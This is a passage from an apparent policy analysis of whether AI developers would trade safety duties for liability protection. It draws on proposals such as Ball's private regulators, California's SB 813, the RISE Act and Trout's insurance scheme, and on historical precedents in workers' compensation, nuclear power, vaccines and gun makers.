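This result depends on the developer having to choose between lobbying for immunity and accepting the safe harbor. If it could lobby for immunity, lose, and then accept the safe harbor, it would try for immunity whenever the chance of success was above 10%. Legislators who want the bargain to work therefore have to make immunity look very unlikely, or withdraw the safe harbor from companies that fight for immunity first, which is hard in practice.

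The standard saves the developer $50 million a year even without a safe harbor, but only because the precautions prevent accidents. The developer could take those precautions voluntarily, so it would want a law only if it expected the law to provide something it couldn't get alone, such as a cap on damages, a legal definition of reasonable care, or the same burden on its rivals.

A developer worth only $4 billion, by contrast, would never gain from the standard. It can't lose more than $4 billion, so the $10 billion cap would be worthless to it, and doing nothing costs it $40 million a year on average, compared with $170 million under the standard. Even with a complete exemption from damages, it would be spending $150 million a year to avoid a $40 million cost. It would lobby for immunity only if the chance of success were above 50%.

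On these figures, a company needs more than $30 billion in assets before the standard pays for itself, but only $20 billion if the safe harbor comes with it. The safe harbor changes the behavior of companies with assets between those two amounts, which is a benefit because $150 million of precautions prevents $200 million of expected harm. Richer companies also get the cap, although they already had reason to take the precautions.

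The large developer might also want a compulsory standard because it would cost the small one $130 million a year more than doing nothing. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of corporate support for climate policy, models how firms that can adapt cheaply may favor regulation because it burdens their competitors more. But a rule can burden competitors without improving safety, so this motive gives a company no particular reason to support an effective standard.

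### Why the liability rule matters

In the example, as under strict liability, meeting the standard reduces accidents but does not protect the developer in court. A strictly liable company wants the legislature to limit damages. It will also want insurance, which replaces a small chance of an enormous bill with a predictable yearly premium.

Under a negligence rule, the company has a reason to want the safety standard itself. Suppose the developer spends the $150 million on precautions, but juries would still find it careless half the time after a disaster. Its expected cost is then $250 million a year. A statute declaring those precautions to be reasonable care would save it $100 million a year, and the developer would prefer to gamble on immunity only if the chance of success exceeded 67.5%.

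An industry cannot easily create this certainty for itself, because following common practice does not settle a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. The court held that it was no excuse that most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A company that wants to know in advance that its precautions are enough has to ask a legislature to set the standard.

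The developer has no reason to ask for a demanding safety standard, because it would prefer a cheaper one that gave the same protection.

### Why industries have asked for national rules

Companies have often asked for national regulation after states threatened to regulate them. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian made this argument in 1985 about the first significant federal air pollution laws, as DeShazo and Freeman (2007) recount in *Timing and form of federal regulation*. Carmakers and soft coal producers faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state rules, so they sought uniform federal standards that would override the state laws.

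The carmakers at first tolerated California's emission standards because they were mild and applied in only one state. Then New York began to discuss writing its own. According to an interview in BloombergQuint's *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018), the industry "panicked" and in 1967 asked Congress for federal standards that would bar every state from setting its own. California fought this and won an exemption.

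DeShazo and Freeman call the general idea defensive preemption theory and apply it to climate change. When states began to limit greenhouse gases, industry wanted a single national rule to replace the state limits. Environmental groups found the state measures inadequate and also turned to Congress. DeShazo and Freeman expected the two sides' interests to converge on a federal cap-and-trade law, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never did. Industry's desire for a national rule may put one on the agenda but not be enough to pass it.

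Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, distinguish federal floors, which states may exceed, from federal ceilings, which they may not. Companies that want to escape state rules need a ceiling, but it can be strict or lax, and the theory does not predict which they will get.

Most of this research concerns conflicting regulations, but some evidence from the 2000s involves lawsuits. CorpWatch's *In Turnaround, Industries Seek Regulations*, a copy of a 2007 New York Times article, reports that makers of toys, cars, fireworks, cigarettes and other products had begun asking for federal mandates that some of them had spent years trying to block. One reason, according to an article in *Business Economics* (2009), was that many industries wanted protection from product liability suits and had failed to win it through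 tort reform, meaning laws that directly restrict lawsuits. Trade associations for toys and groceries supported stricter federal controls on their products, while the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers largely continued to oppose regulation.

A federal safety rule could protect companies from some state lawsuits. In 2006 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a flammability standard for mattresses and stated that it would preempt conflicting state law, "including rules of tort law". Industry lawyers defended such statements as relief from differing state requirements. Joan Claybrook, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called them a "sneak attack on consumer rights", according to an article on the website of the law firm Hollingsworth LLP (2020).

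The findings about state regulations apply only partly to lawsuits. Two states can require incompatible designs, which may prevent a company from selling one product nationwide. Negligence law rarely creates such conflicts. An AI developer can release the same model everywhere, take enough care to satisfy the most demanding state, and pay damages where it loses. But a company can read a regulation before it designs a product, while a jury decides whether the company took enough care only after an accident. Lawsuits may therefore create less demand for uniformity than conflicting regulations do, but more demand for a clear definition of care.

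Preempting lawsuits also takes away more than preempting state emission limits does. If Congress replaces fifty state emission limits with one, a limit still exists, but if it displaces state tort law, victims lose their compensation unless Congress provides another source. David Vladeck, in a white paper for the American Constitution Society, notes that tort law has traditionally operated alongside regulation and that Congress has rarely displaced it expressly. Developers who ask for preemption of lawsuits are asking for something closer to immunity than the carmakers wanted in 1967, and they should expect more resistance.

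### What a safe harbor protects

Legislators can write a safe harbor as a complete defense, a rebuttable presumption of care or a damages cap. A complete defense defeats the victim's claim if the company met the conditions. Under a rebuttable presumption of care, the court assumes the company was careful until the victim produces evidence that it was not. A damages cap lets the victim win but limits what the company pays.

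A complete defense or a cap on liability would help a company under either negligence or strict liability, but a presumption that it took reasonable care would help only under negligence.

The table shows the same imaginary $50 billion developer after it has adopted the standard. The row for the presumption assumes a negligence rule under which victims would still win 20% of the time. The last column gives the most the developer would pay each year for a further precaution that would halve the remaining risk and save society $100 million a year.

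| Protection | Developer's expected yearly cost | Most it would pay for the further precaution |
|---|---|---|
| None, and always liable | $350 million | $100 million |
| Damages cap of $10 billion | $200 million | $25 million |
| Presumption of care | $190 million | $20 million |
| Complete defense | $150 million | $0 |

Stronger protection from liability makes it easier to persuade the company to accept the safety standard, but it also weakens the company's incentive to do more than the standard requires.

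### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has designed the most detailed version of this bargain for frontier developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license several competing private regulators, each of which would write its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose a regulator, submit to yearly audits, and receive a certificate.

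A certified developer would have a complete defense against tort claims for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private regulator withdrew the certificate. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models. The families in the worm case could still sue, because the worm escaped during the company's own tests.

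Ball wants to protect developers from misuse claims because he regards AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence has so many possible uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable, which would leave developers exposed to an unlimited range of claims. The comparison is reasonable, but many platform industries are, as Ball observes, among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his scheme would be voluntary.

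The scheme is voluntary, so it depends on the liability that Ball criticizes. Companies would join to escape lawsuits, so those with little to lose in a lawsuit would have little reason to. The $4 billion developer would stay out unless its customers insisted on a certificate. Ball thinks reputation may be a strong incentive, especially for developers that sell to businesses in regulated industries.

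Ball also suggests weaker versions. The complete defense could apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, companies would get either a presumption of care or no protection. Alternatively, the presumption could replace the complete defense for every claim. Ball expects some companies would then decline to take part.

### California's SB 813

California came close to testing the idea. SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, closely resembled Ball's plan. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the private certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there.

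The bill's original protection was much broader than Ball's. A model's certification at the time of the injury was a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, whether or not anyone had misused the model. Only intentional misconduct was excluded. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

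In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that protected only developers. A victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This presumption was weak and would probably have added little, because a company can already use its certificate as evidence of care.

Consumer lawyers and business groups opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider good certification standards and should be free to disregard bad ones. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's vague terms, the attorney general's lack of technical expertise, and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. The business opposition fits poorly with the four-option model, which predicts that exposed companies would welcome near-total protection. But these groups represent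 many businesses that face little risk of a catastrophic claim, so their position is weak evidence about frontier developers.

SB 813 is now law, but amendments removed its presumption of care, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission* (2026) records a 31–7 Senate vote in January 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a 67–6 Assembly vote on August 30. The bill became law on September 9. The final version gives a state agency until 2028 to take steps toward selecting and regulating independent organizations that assess AI risks. A good assessment might still help a developer show a jury that it was careful, but it carries no special legal protection.

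### The federal RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would offer AI developers a complete defense against lawsuits in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it in June 2025. The defense would cover errors that an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. State law could not override the protection.

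To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction. It would also have to warn professionals about known ways the product fails.

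After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, the developer would have 30 days to update the documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the defense only if the delay caused the harm. The defense would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

The sponsor's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denies that the bill grants blanket immunity, since developers must disclose information that helps professionals choose their tools. The required disclosures are substantial, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety, so developers that make them are nearly immune from liability for the quality of their products. A developer could qualify by accurately describing a product that makes many mistakes.

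The bill also has little to do with catastrophes. It would not affect claims by the victims of an escaped worm, because they are not a professional's clients. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Paperwork and frozen standards

Critics of safe harbors expect companies to do only what earns the protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety and certifiers lowering their standards to attract customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that even a conditional shield could "ossify" safety practices while researchers still understand AI safety poorly. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also cautions lawmakers against fixing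 expectations too early.

For example, if the further precaution in the last table cost the imaginary developer $60 million a year, it would be worth buying, since it prevents $100 million of expected harm. The developer would buy it if fully liable, but not if it had any of the three protections.

Kierans and colleagues describe empty compliance in Japan, where nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable information while formal procedures continued. They still favor certification for AI, and cite the 1957 cap on American nuclear operators' liability as a way to encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards. To prevent empty compliance, they would make companies document how they deal with new dangers, although companies can treat that as a formality too.

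Ball's answer is to punish lax private regulators. If one ignores a developer's violations, the government can revoke the regulator's license, and every company it certified loses protection. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known for leniency. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. If one regulator had certified most of the frontier developers, the government might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits because of one company's conduct. Revoking the license after a disaster helps the victims only if the revocation applies to their claims. Under the first version of SB 813 it would not have applied, because the defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury occurred.

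Limiting the protection to smaller accidents seems more promising. If the protection did not cover accidents above Ball's $500 million threshold, the imaginary developer would remain fully liable for a $40 billion disaster and would still pay for the further precaution. It would join the scheme to escape everyday lawsuits, and the private regulator could demand precautions against catastrophe in return. But people with ordinary injuries would lose claims they have today, and developers would have less reason to prevent those injuries.

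Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a smaller reward that avoids much of the problem. A legislature could require developers to investigate and document their models' dangers, and treat that work as evidence of care. This would reduce developers' fear that an internal study will only help plaintiffs, without excusing a company that finds a danger and ignores it.

How much harm a frozen standard does depends on the company's wealth. A developer worth $4 billion would spend no more than $10 million a year on the further precaution even if it were fully liable, so a safe harbor would remove little incentive. But that developer would not join a voluntary scheme, so it would meet even the basic standard only if a legislature made that standard compulsory.

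## Industries that took on duties in exchange for limited liability

Three groups of American companies have taken on new duties in exchange for limits on their liability: employers with dangerous workplaces, nuclear power companies, and childhood vaccine makers. All three asked legislators for protection because they faced or feared lawsuits. The companies mostly wanted the limits. Others usually pushed for the safety duties, although employers in Washington State are a partial exception.

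### Workers' compensation

In 1900, an American worker injured on the job had to prove that the employer had been careless. The employer could still avoid liability by showing that the worker had knowingly accepted the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had also been careless. About half the families of workers killed on the job received a payment, which averaged about a year's income, according to a history by Fishback, an economist at the University of Arizona.

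These defenses then weakened quickly. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) counts seven states in 1900 with laws that limited at least one of the defenses for employers other than railroads, and 23 by 1911. Over the same years, workplace accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490. Premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance rose from $63.7 million to $225.3 million in 1967 dollars, partly because employers bought more coverage and partly because it cost more.

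Uncertainty seems to have cost employers more than the payments themselves. After Ohio weakened all three defenses in 1910, payments to injured married men in the county around Cleveland rose by about 16%. An official of the insurer Aetna testified that premiums had gone up by between 100% and 500%. (He denied that insurers had lobbied for the law in order to charge more.)

Employers first tried to solve the problem by contract, asking workers to agree before any accident to give up the right to sue in return for guaranteed benefits. Courts generally refused to enforce these contracts, and 28 states had statutes against them, so employers needed legislation to make the exchange binding.

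Employers in Washington State asked for something close to a safe harbor. In 1902 the state's supreme court ruled that an employer could no longer send a worker back to an unguarded machine and then argue that the worker had accepted the danger. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006) describes how employers responded by pressing for a factory inspection law, which passed in 1903. Breaking the inspection rules now counted as negligence, but a factory that passed inspection received a safety certificate, and some lower courts let certified employers use the old defense again.

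The supreme court rejected this, holding that a missing guard was negligence even if the factory had a certificate. In 1905, employers persuaded the legislature to require "reasonable" safeguards instead of "proper" ones, but the court then reasoned that any machine that had caused an accident must have lacked the necessary safeguards. By 1910, the price of liability insurance for a new model plant with every safety device had more than tripled, from $0.45 to $1.50 per $100 of payroll. Washington adopted compulsory workers' compensation in 1911, nine years after the first ruling.

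The Washington employers sought a safety law because they valued the certificate. The episode also shows that judges may decline to infer protection from a safe harbor that doesn't state it explicitly.

National organizations came to support workers' compensation a little later. The National Civic Federation, a group of corporate leaders and conservative unions, worked on a compensation bill between 1908 and 1910. The National Association of Manufacturers recommended voluntary accident insurance in 1910 and endorsed workers' compensation the next year. The American Federation of Labor had begun supporting it in 1909, after years of trying to remove employers' legal defenses and finding that many injured workers still got nothing. Forty-three states passed compensation laws between 1911 and 1921, so the typical gap between rising liability exposure and a new law was about ten years.

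Under these laws, employers had to pay for nearly every injury at work, whoever was at fault. In return, workers lost the right to sue for negligence. In New Jersey, the family of an average-wage worker killed in an accident could expect $6.67 a week for almost six years, worth about two and a half years' earnings. Employers fought hard to keep benefits at or below two-thirds of lost wages, and they succeeded.

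Most states made the scheme optional for employers because New York's highest court had struck down a compulsory law in 1911. But employers that stayed out lost all three defenses, which made joining more attractive. New Hampshire instead let workers choose after an accident whether to take the benefits or sue. Only 19 employers there signed up, probably because joining did not protect them from being sued.

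### Who gained, and whether liability was the cause

Employers recovered some of the cost of workers' compensation by paying lower wages. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000), Fishback and Kantor find that spending on benefits as a share of payroll rose by 75% to 200%. They also compare wages in coal mining, lumber and the building trades as states adopted the laws. Nonunion coal miners' wages fell enough to cancel the whole gain in expected benefits, and nonunion lumber workers' wages fell enough to cancel much of it, while union members' wages fell far less.

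Nonunion workers may still have been better off, because they had found it hard to buy accident insurance. Aetna, for example, would insure some coal miners' lives for no more than $250. Fishback and Kantor test this with a government survey of 7,475 working families from 1917 to 1919. Families saved less where accident benefits were higher, which fits the idea that they had been saving because they could not get enough insurance. Fishback and Kantor estimate that a worker who moved from Virginia, which still used negligence rules, to Maryland, which had a compensation law, could have saved roughly a fifth less in a year.

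Insurers also gained. Their workers' compensation premiums rose from zero in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, nearly three times their estimated loss in liability premiums. But they opposed bills that set up state insurance funds.

Fishback and Kantor estimate the chance that a state without a workers' compensation law would adopt one in a given year. A law that had weakened employers' defenses raised that chance by 7.9 percentage points, after controlling for unions, industry and politics. Liability laws that merely restated the existing rules had no such association, which is evidence that employers' exposure to liability mattered, and not just a general taste for labor legislation. States with more court cases and higher liability premiums also tended to adopt earlier, while the danger of a state's industries made little difference.

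But union strength had a larger effect than any other factor. Unions had also campaigned for many of the liability laws, so their effect is difficult to separate from that of the laws. Fishback and Kantor control for unions, but their measure is rough because they infer each state's union strength from its mix of industries and national membership rates. Several European countries had adopted workers' compensation in the late nineteenth century, and Theodore Roosevelt's 1912 presidential campaign did better in the states that acted early. American states would probably have passed these laws eventually without a liability crisis. The crisis seems to have made them pass the laws sooner and turned employers from opponents into supporters.

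Large manufacturers were especially keen on workers' compensation laws. In the states that adopted them before 1913, 29.5% of manufacturing workers were in establishments with more than 500 employees, compared with 17.9% in the states that adopted them after 1916. Fishback and Kantor suggest that the cost of preventing and insuring accidents fell more heavily on smaller competitors, which fits the idea that companies favor rules that burden their rivals.

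### Workplace safety after the bargain

Compensation laws required employers to pay for accidents but did not specify how to prevent them. Insurers gave employers an incentive to prevent accidents by charging higher premiums in dangerous industries and giving some discounts to safer firms. But guaranteed benefits also meant that workers lost less if they were injured, which weakened their own incentive to avoid risks, a form of moral hazard.

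The results differed by industry. Fishback and Kantor review a 1976 study by James Chelius, who found that both liability laws and compensation laws reduced deaths from machinery. David Buffum reanalyzed the same data in 1992 with more control variables, and in some versions of his analysis the effect was smaller and he could not rule out that it was zero.

In coal mining, Fishback found that compensation laws were associated with a 28% increase in the death rate, and liability laws with a 20% increase. Miners were paid by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost income. Under the old rules, he also risked getting nothing if the roof fell on him. Once he could count on compensation, he had more reason to work faster. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay for the injuries than to hire more supervisors, because a foreman might need a whole day to visit 60 men scattered through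 a mine, while a factory foreman could see that many in two hours. Better reporting of deaths might explain part of the increase.

The same coal companies' support for compensation did not extend to safety rules in general. Fishback finds that states with larger mines had clearly smaller inspection budgets per miner and somewhat narrower safety codes, though the latter result is statistically weak. In West Virginia in 1910, miners were the defendants in 159 of the 163 prosecutions under the mining laws. In manufacturing, states with larger establishments created factory inspectors sooner, but Fishback's evidence does not establish whether reformers forced inspection on large firms or large firms wanted it imposed on their smaller rivals.

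### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry asked for protection from liability before it had hurt anyone. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Reactor suppliers, including Westinghouse, told legislators that they would not risk their companies on a technology whose worst accidents they could not insure against. In 1957, the government study WASH-740 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers were willing to cover $60 million.

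Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three years after it had allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. The act required a reactor's owner to carry $60 million in private insurance. The federal government promised another $500 million, and the act capped liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the estimated property damage in the worst case.

Congress changed the arrangement in 1975 so that the industry's own funds would gradually replace federal backing. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, those funds passed $560 million in November 1982, when the commission licensed the 80th large reactor. Federal backing for large reactors then effectively ended.

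Payments now work as follows, using the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

1. The insurance for the plant where the accident happened pays first, up to $500 million.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the country share the remaining cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds $15.0 billion. They pay only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year.
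3. A 5% surcharge can raise the total from $15.5 billion to about $16.3 billion. Liability ends there. Victims who are owed more would depend on Congress.

The reactor's owner also bears all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. This protected suppliers, which had more to lose than many of the utilities that bought their reactors. After a severe release, the owner must give up most of its legal defenses, which gives victims something close to strict liability.

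The companies had asked for the cap, and in exchange they accepted the insurance, the lost defenses and the shared payments. Congress could demand more over time because the authority to cover new reactors kept expiring. It has renewed that authority five times, changing the terms in several of the renewals. The latest renewal, in 2024, runs until the end of 2065, so Congress will have less leverage until then.

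The Atomic Energy Commission, which preceded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, already licensed reactors and set safety rules under the 1954 law. Fear of liability therefore explains the insurance scheme, but not why nuclear safety regulation exists.

### How the nuclear scheme affects safety

Under the scheme, the owner of a single reactor would pay only a small share of the damage from an accident there. If the accident did $15.5 billion of damage to the public, insurance would pay $500 million and the owner would pay $158 million, about 1% of the total. Owners of other reactors would pay nearly all the rest. Liability alone would do little to make such an owner careful, so its care would depend largely on whether insurers and other owners watch it closely.

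Nuclear companies have good reason to care about safety at each other's plants, since a company with 20 reactors could owe almost $3.2 billion for an accident at a plant it doesn't own. The insurers also share their risk through a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which writes all the liability policies. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the pool sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the owners. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body.

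The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. It normally keeps its findings private, but when one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

However, liability to the public was probably not the main reason the industry founded the institute. It did so in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act. Arceneaux and colleagues put liability payments and legal costs from the accident at $71 million, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million. A nuclear company that has a serious accident loses an expensive plant, and every other company fears losing its license and the public's trust. Trout also lists peer pressure, shared reputation and the constant threat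 of government action among the reasons the institute works.

Three Mile Island remains the largest nuclear accident in the United States, and it had no detectable effects on anyone's health. No accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance. From 1957 to 2018, the insurers handled claims from 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. This is a good record, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to the liability scheme, because every large American reactor has operated under both the scheme and federal safety regulation.

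### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics say the cap lets nuclear companies avoid the full cost of their risks. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and Arceneaux and colleagues give a total above $200 billion. The liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

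The yearly value of the subsidy is the annual chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage above the liability cap. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion in damage. With a cap of $16 billion, the public bears the other $84 billion, so the subsidy is worth $840,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $8.4 million a year. Much of the disagreement about the subsidy is over this probability.

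Without a cap, though, most owners could not pay the full damages from a disaster of that size. If an owner had $10 billion in assets, victims could collect that plus its insurance, compared with about $16 billion under the scheme. Supporters stress this and add that the scheme would pay victims sooner and with more certainty. The cap is most valuable to companies rich enough to pay more than the limit, which helps explain why the large suppliers cared about it so much. The industry still regards the liability limits as a condition for building new reactors.

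### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout wants to copy much of this scheme for frontier developers. A developer would be strictly and exclusively liable for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, meaning events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

The insurance mandate is meant to address two problems. Developers are judgment-proof for the largest disasters, and there may be a winner's curse, in which the developers that get ahead are the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns a vague future loss into a yearly bill that developers have to pay even if they think the risk is low.

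Trout argues that a liability cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability does. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would only discourage development. Making the developer exclusively liable would reduce litigation and let insurers know how much they could lose.

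The argument about assets works for a developer worth $50 billion but not for Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars. A $200 billion cap would reduce what Alphabet could owe, and compulsory insurance would not make up the difference. A legislature could fix this by making the cap rise with the company's assets.

Trout also claims that insurers would act somewhat like regulators. In most markets, an insurer that pays for safety research helps its competitors as much as itself, and one that makes heavy demands loses customers. Trout expects AI insurers to form a single pool, as nuclear insurers did, because no single insurer could carry the risk. With no competitors, the pool could make heavy demands without losing customers and would keep the benefit of its own research. It would also have reason to lobby for stricter safety rules. If this is right, insurers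 might push for regulation even if developers never asked for it.

That depends on whether insurers can tell safe developers from dangerous ones. Nuclear insurers' engineers inspect machines whose failures people understand fairly well, and they work alongside a regulator with its own inspectors. It is uncertain whether insurers could do the same for AI, or would offer enough cover. Trout does not claim that insurance could replace regulation.

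*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) narrows the proposal to a mandate covering only catastrophic risks. The mandate would encourage a few large developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together, and would forbid a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without legislation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although the article states that the company did not fund the research.

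### Childhood vaccines

Vaccine makers faced a much faster crisis. In the early 1980s, many parents believed that the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had caused brain damage in their children. Later research largely failed to support this. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine product liability suits against makers of the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and were filing more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade.

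Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. It raised its price sharply, to $11.40 a dose in 1986, and attributed about $8 of that to liability. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, about four years after the suits began to multiply, and the compensation program opened in 1988. A family with an injured child must first apply to a no-fault fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. The family does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or, for injuries on an official list, that the vaccine caused the injury. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A family that rejects the award can still sue, but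 it cannot recover for unavoidable side effects if the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court read this limit to rule out all claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

The act also created safety duties. Manufacturers must keep safety records for each batch, doctors must give parents written information about the risks, and both must report certain injuries to the government. Manufacturers had mainly wanted the fund to replace lawsuits altogether, while parents' groups pressed for the reporting and information rules and for keeping some right to sue.

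The cause is clearer here than in the other two cases because the lawsuits came first, companies left the market, and Congress acted to keep the vaccine available. Without the suits, Congress would have had little reason to limit liability in 1986, but the parents' campaign put safety duties into the bargain. The compensation program was also part of a larger bill that made it easier to export drugs, which the pharmaceutical industry wanted for other reasons. The industry's support for that bill is therefore weak evidence of its view of the reporting rules.

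The reporting duties have helped at least once. In 1999, doctors' reports linked a new rotavirus vaccine to a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it about a year after its approval. The evidence on vaccine design is less favorable to the bargain. Japan began using a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Bruesewitz*, argued that without design claims nobody would make manufacturers keep up with scientific progress. But the United States switched to the safer vaccine after the act had limited liability, so lawsuits were not the only possible route to better designs.

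### How these industries differ from frontier AI

| Industry | Number of companies | Loss data | Worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces around 1910 | Hundreds of thousands of employers | Thousands of deaths and far more injuries every year | A few hundred deaths in one mine or factory |
| Nuclear power | Owners of 95 large reactors | One large American accident in almost seven decades | About $90 billion to more than $200 billion, at Fukushima |
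| Childhood vaccines | A few, and sometimes only one for a given vaccine | Reports from millions of doses a year | Individual injuries, possibly repeated in many children |
| Frontier AI | About five leading American developers | Few serious incidents, and models that change within months | Unknown, and possibly more than any developer could pay |

Workers' compensation depended on accidents being common. About 2 in every 1,000 manufacturing workers died in an accident each year, and around 120 had an injury that kept them off work for longer than the waiting period for benefits. An insurer could estimate that New Jersey's law would cost 1.19% of a typical worker's earnings, but nobody can make that calculation for an AI catastrophe. No-fault compensation might be practical for more routine AI injuries, once there were enough of them to estimate the cost.

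Vaccine makers are closer to AI developers in number, but each vaccine changes slowly and goes through clinical trials before anyone can sell it. When a vaccine causes injuries, doctors can usually stop using it before the damage becomes a national disaster. A fund that pays for injuries one at a time would be of little use if a single event could harm millions of people.

Nuclear power is the best match for the size of the risk, but its system of shared payments needs many members. Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners would pay after an accident, or $40 billion to reach Trout's $200 billion. A disaster that ruined one developer might cut the value of the others just when they had to pay. Reactors also stay much the same for decades, so inspectors can learn from one plant what to look for in another, whereas developers replace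 their models far more often.

AI developers are also in a different bargaining position from nuclear suppliers and vaccine makers. Nuclear suppliers said they would not build without protection, and vaccine makers left the market, so legislators who wanted the electricity and the vaccines offered limits on liability. Frontier developers already build and sell their models without general protection from lawsuits, so legislators have less need to offer them a cap, and developers have less need to accept new duties to get one.

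## Industries that won legal protection with few new safety duties

Gun makers, online platforms and makers of small aircraft all won protection from lawsuits without taking on many new safety duties. One gun maker did accept safety terms to settle its lawsuits, but a backlash from its customers nearly ruined it.

### Smith & Wesson's settlement

In October 1998, New Orleans sued gun makers for selling guns without locks or other safety devices. The next month, Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) explains that New Orleans complained about unsafe designs, while Chicago objected to marketing that, according to the city, fed the illegal gun trade and raised its police and hospital costs. Dozens of other cities also sued. In December 1999, the federal housing department, HUD,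 threatened another suit on behalf of the country's 3,200 public housing authorities.

Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a critical account of the industry, describes the negotiations. HUD called five manufacturers, and only Ed Shultz, the chief executive of Smith & Wesson, was willing to talk. His company was the largest American handgun maker and faced more than 30 lawsuits. Glock joined the talks in February 2000 but left within weeks, partly because its lawyer did not believe that "smart guns", which only an authorized person can fire, were feasible.

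Smith & Wesson signed on March 17, 2000. According to the government's summary, HUD (2000), the company agreed to:

- fit locks and other child-safety devices on all its guns
- spend 2% of its revenue on smart guns and use the technology in all new designs within three years
- sell only through dealers that checked every buyer's background and made anyone buying several guns wait two weeks for all but the first
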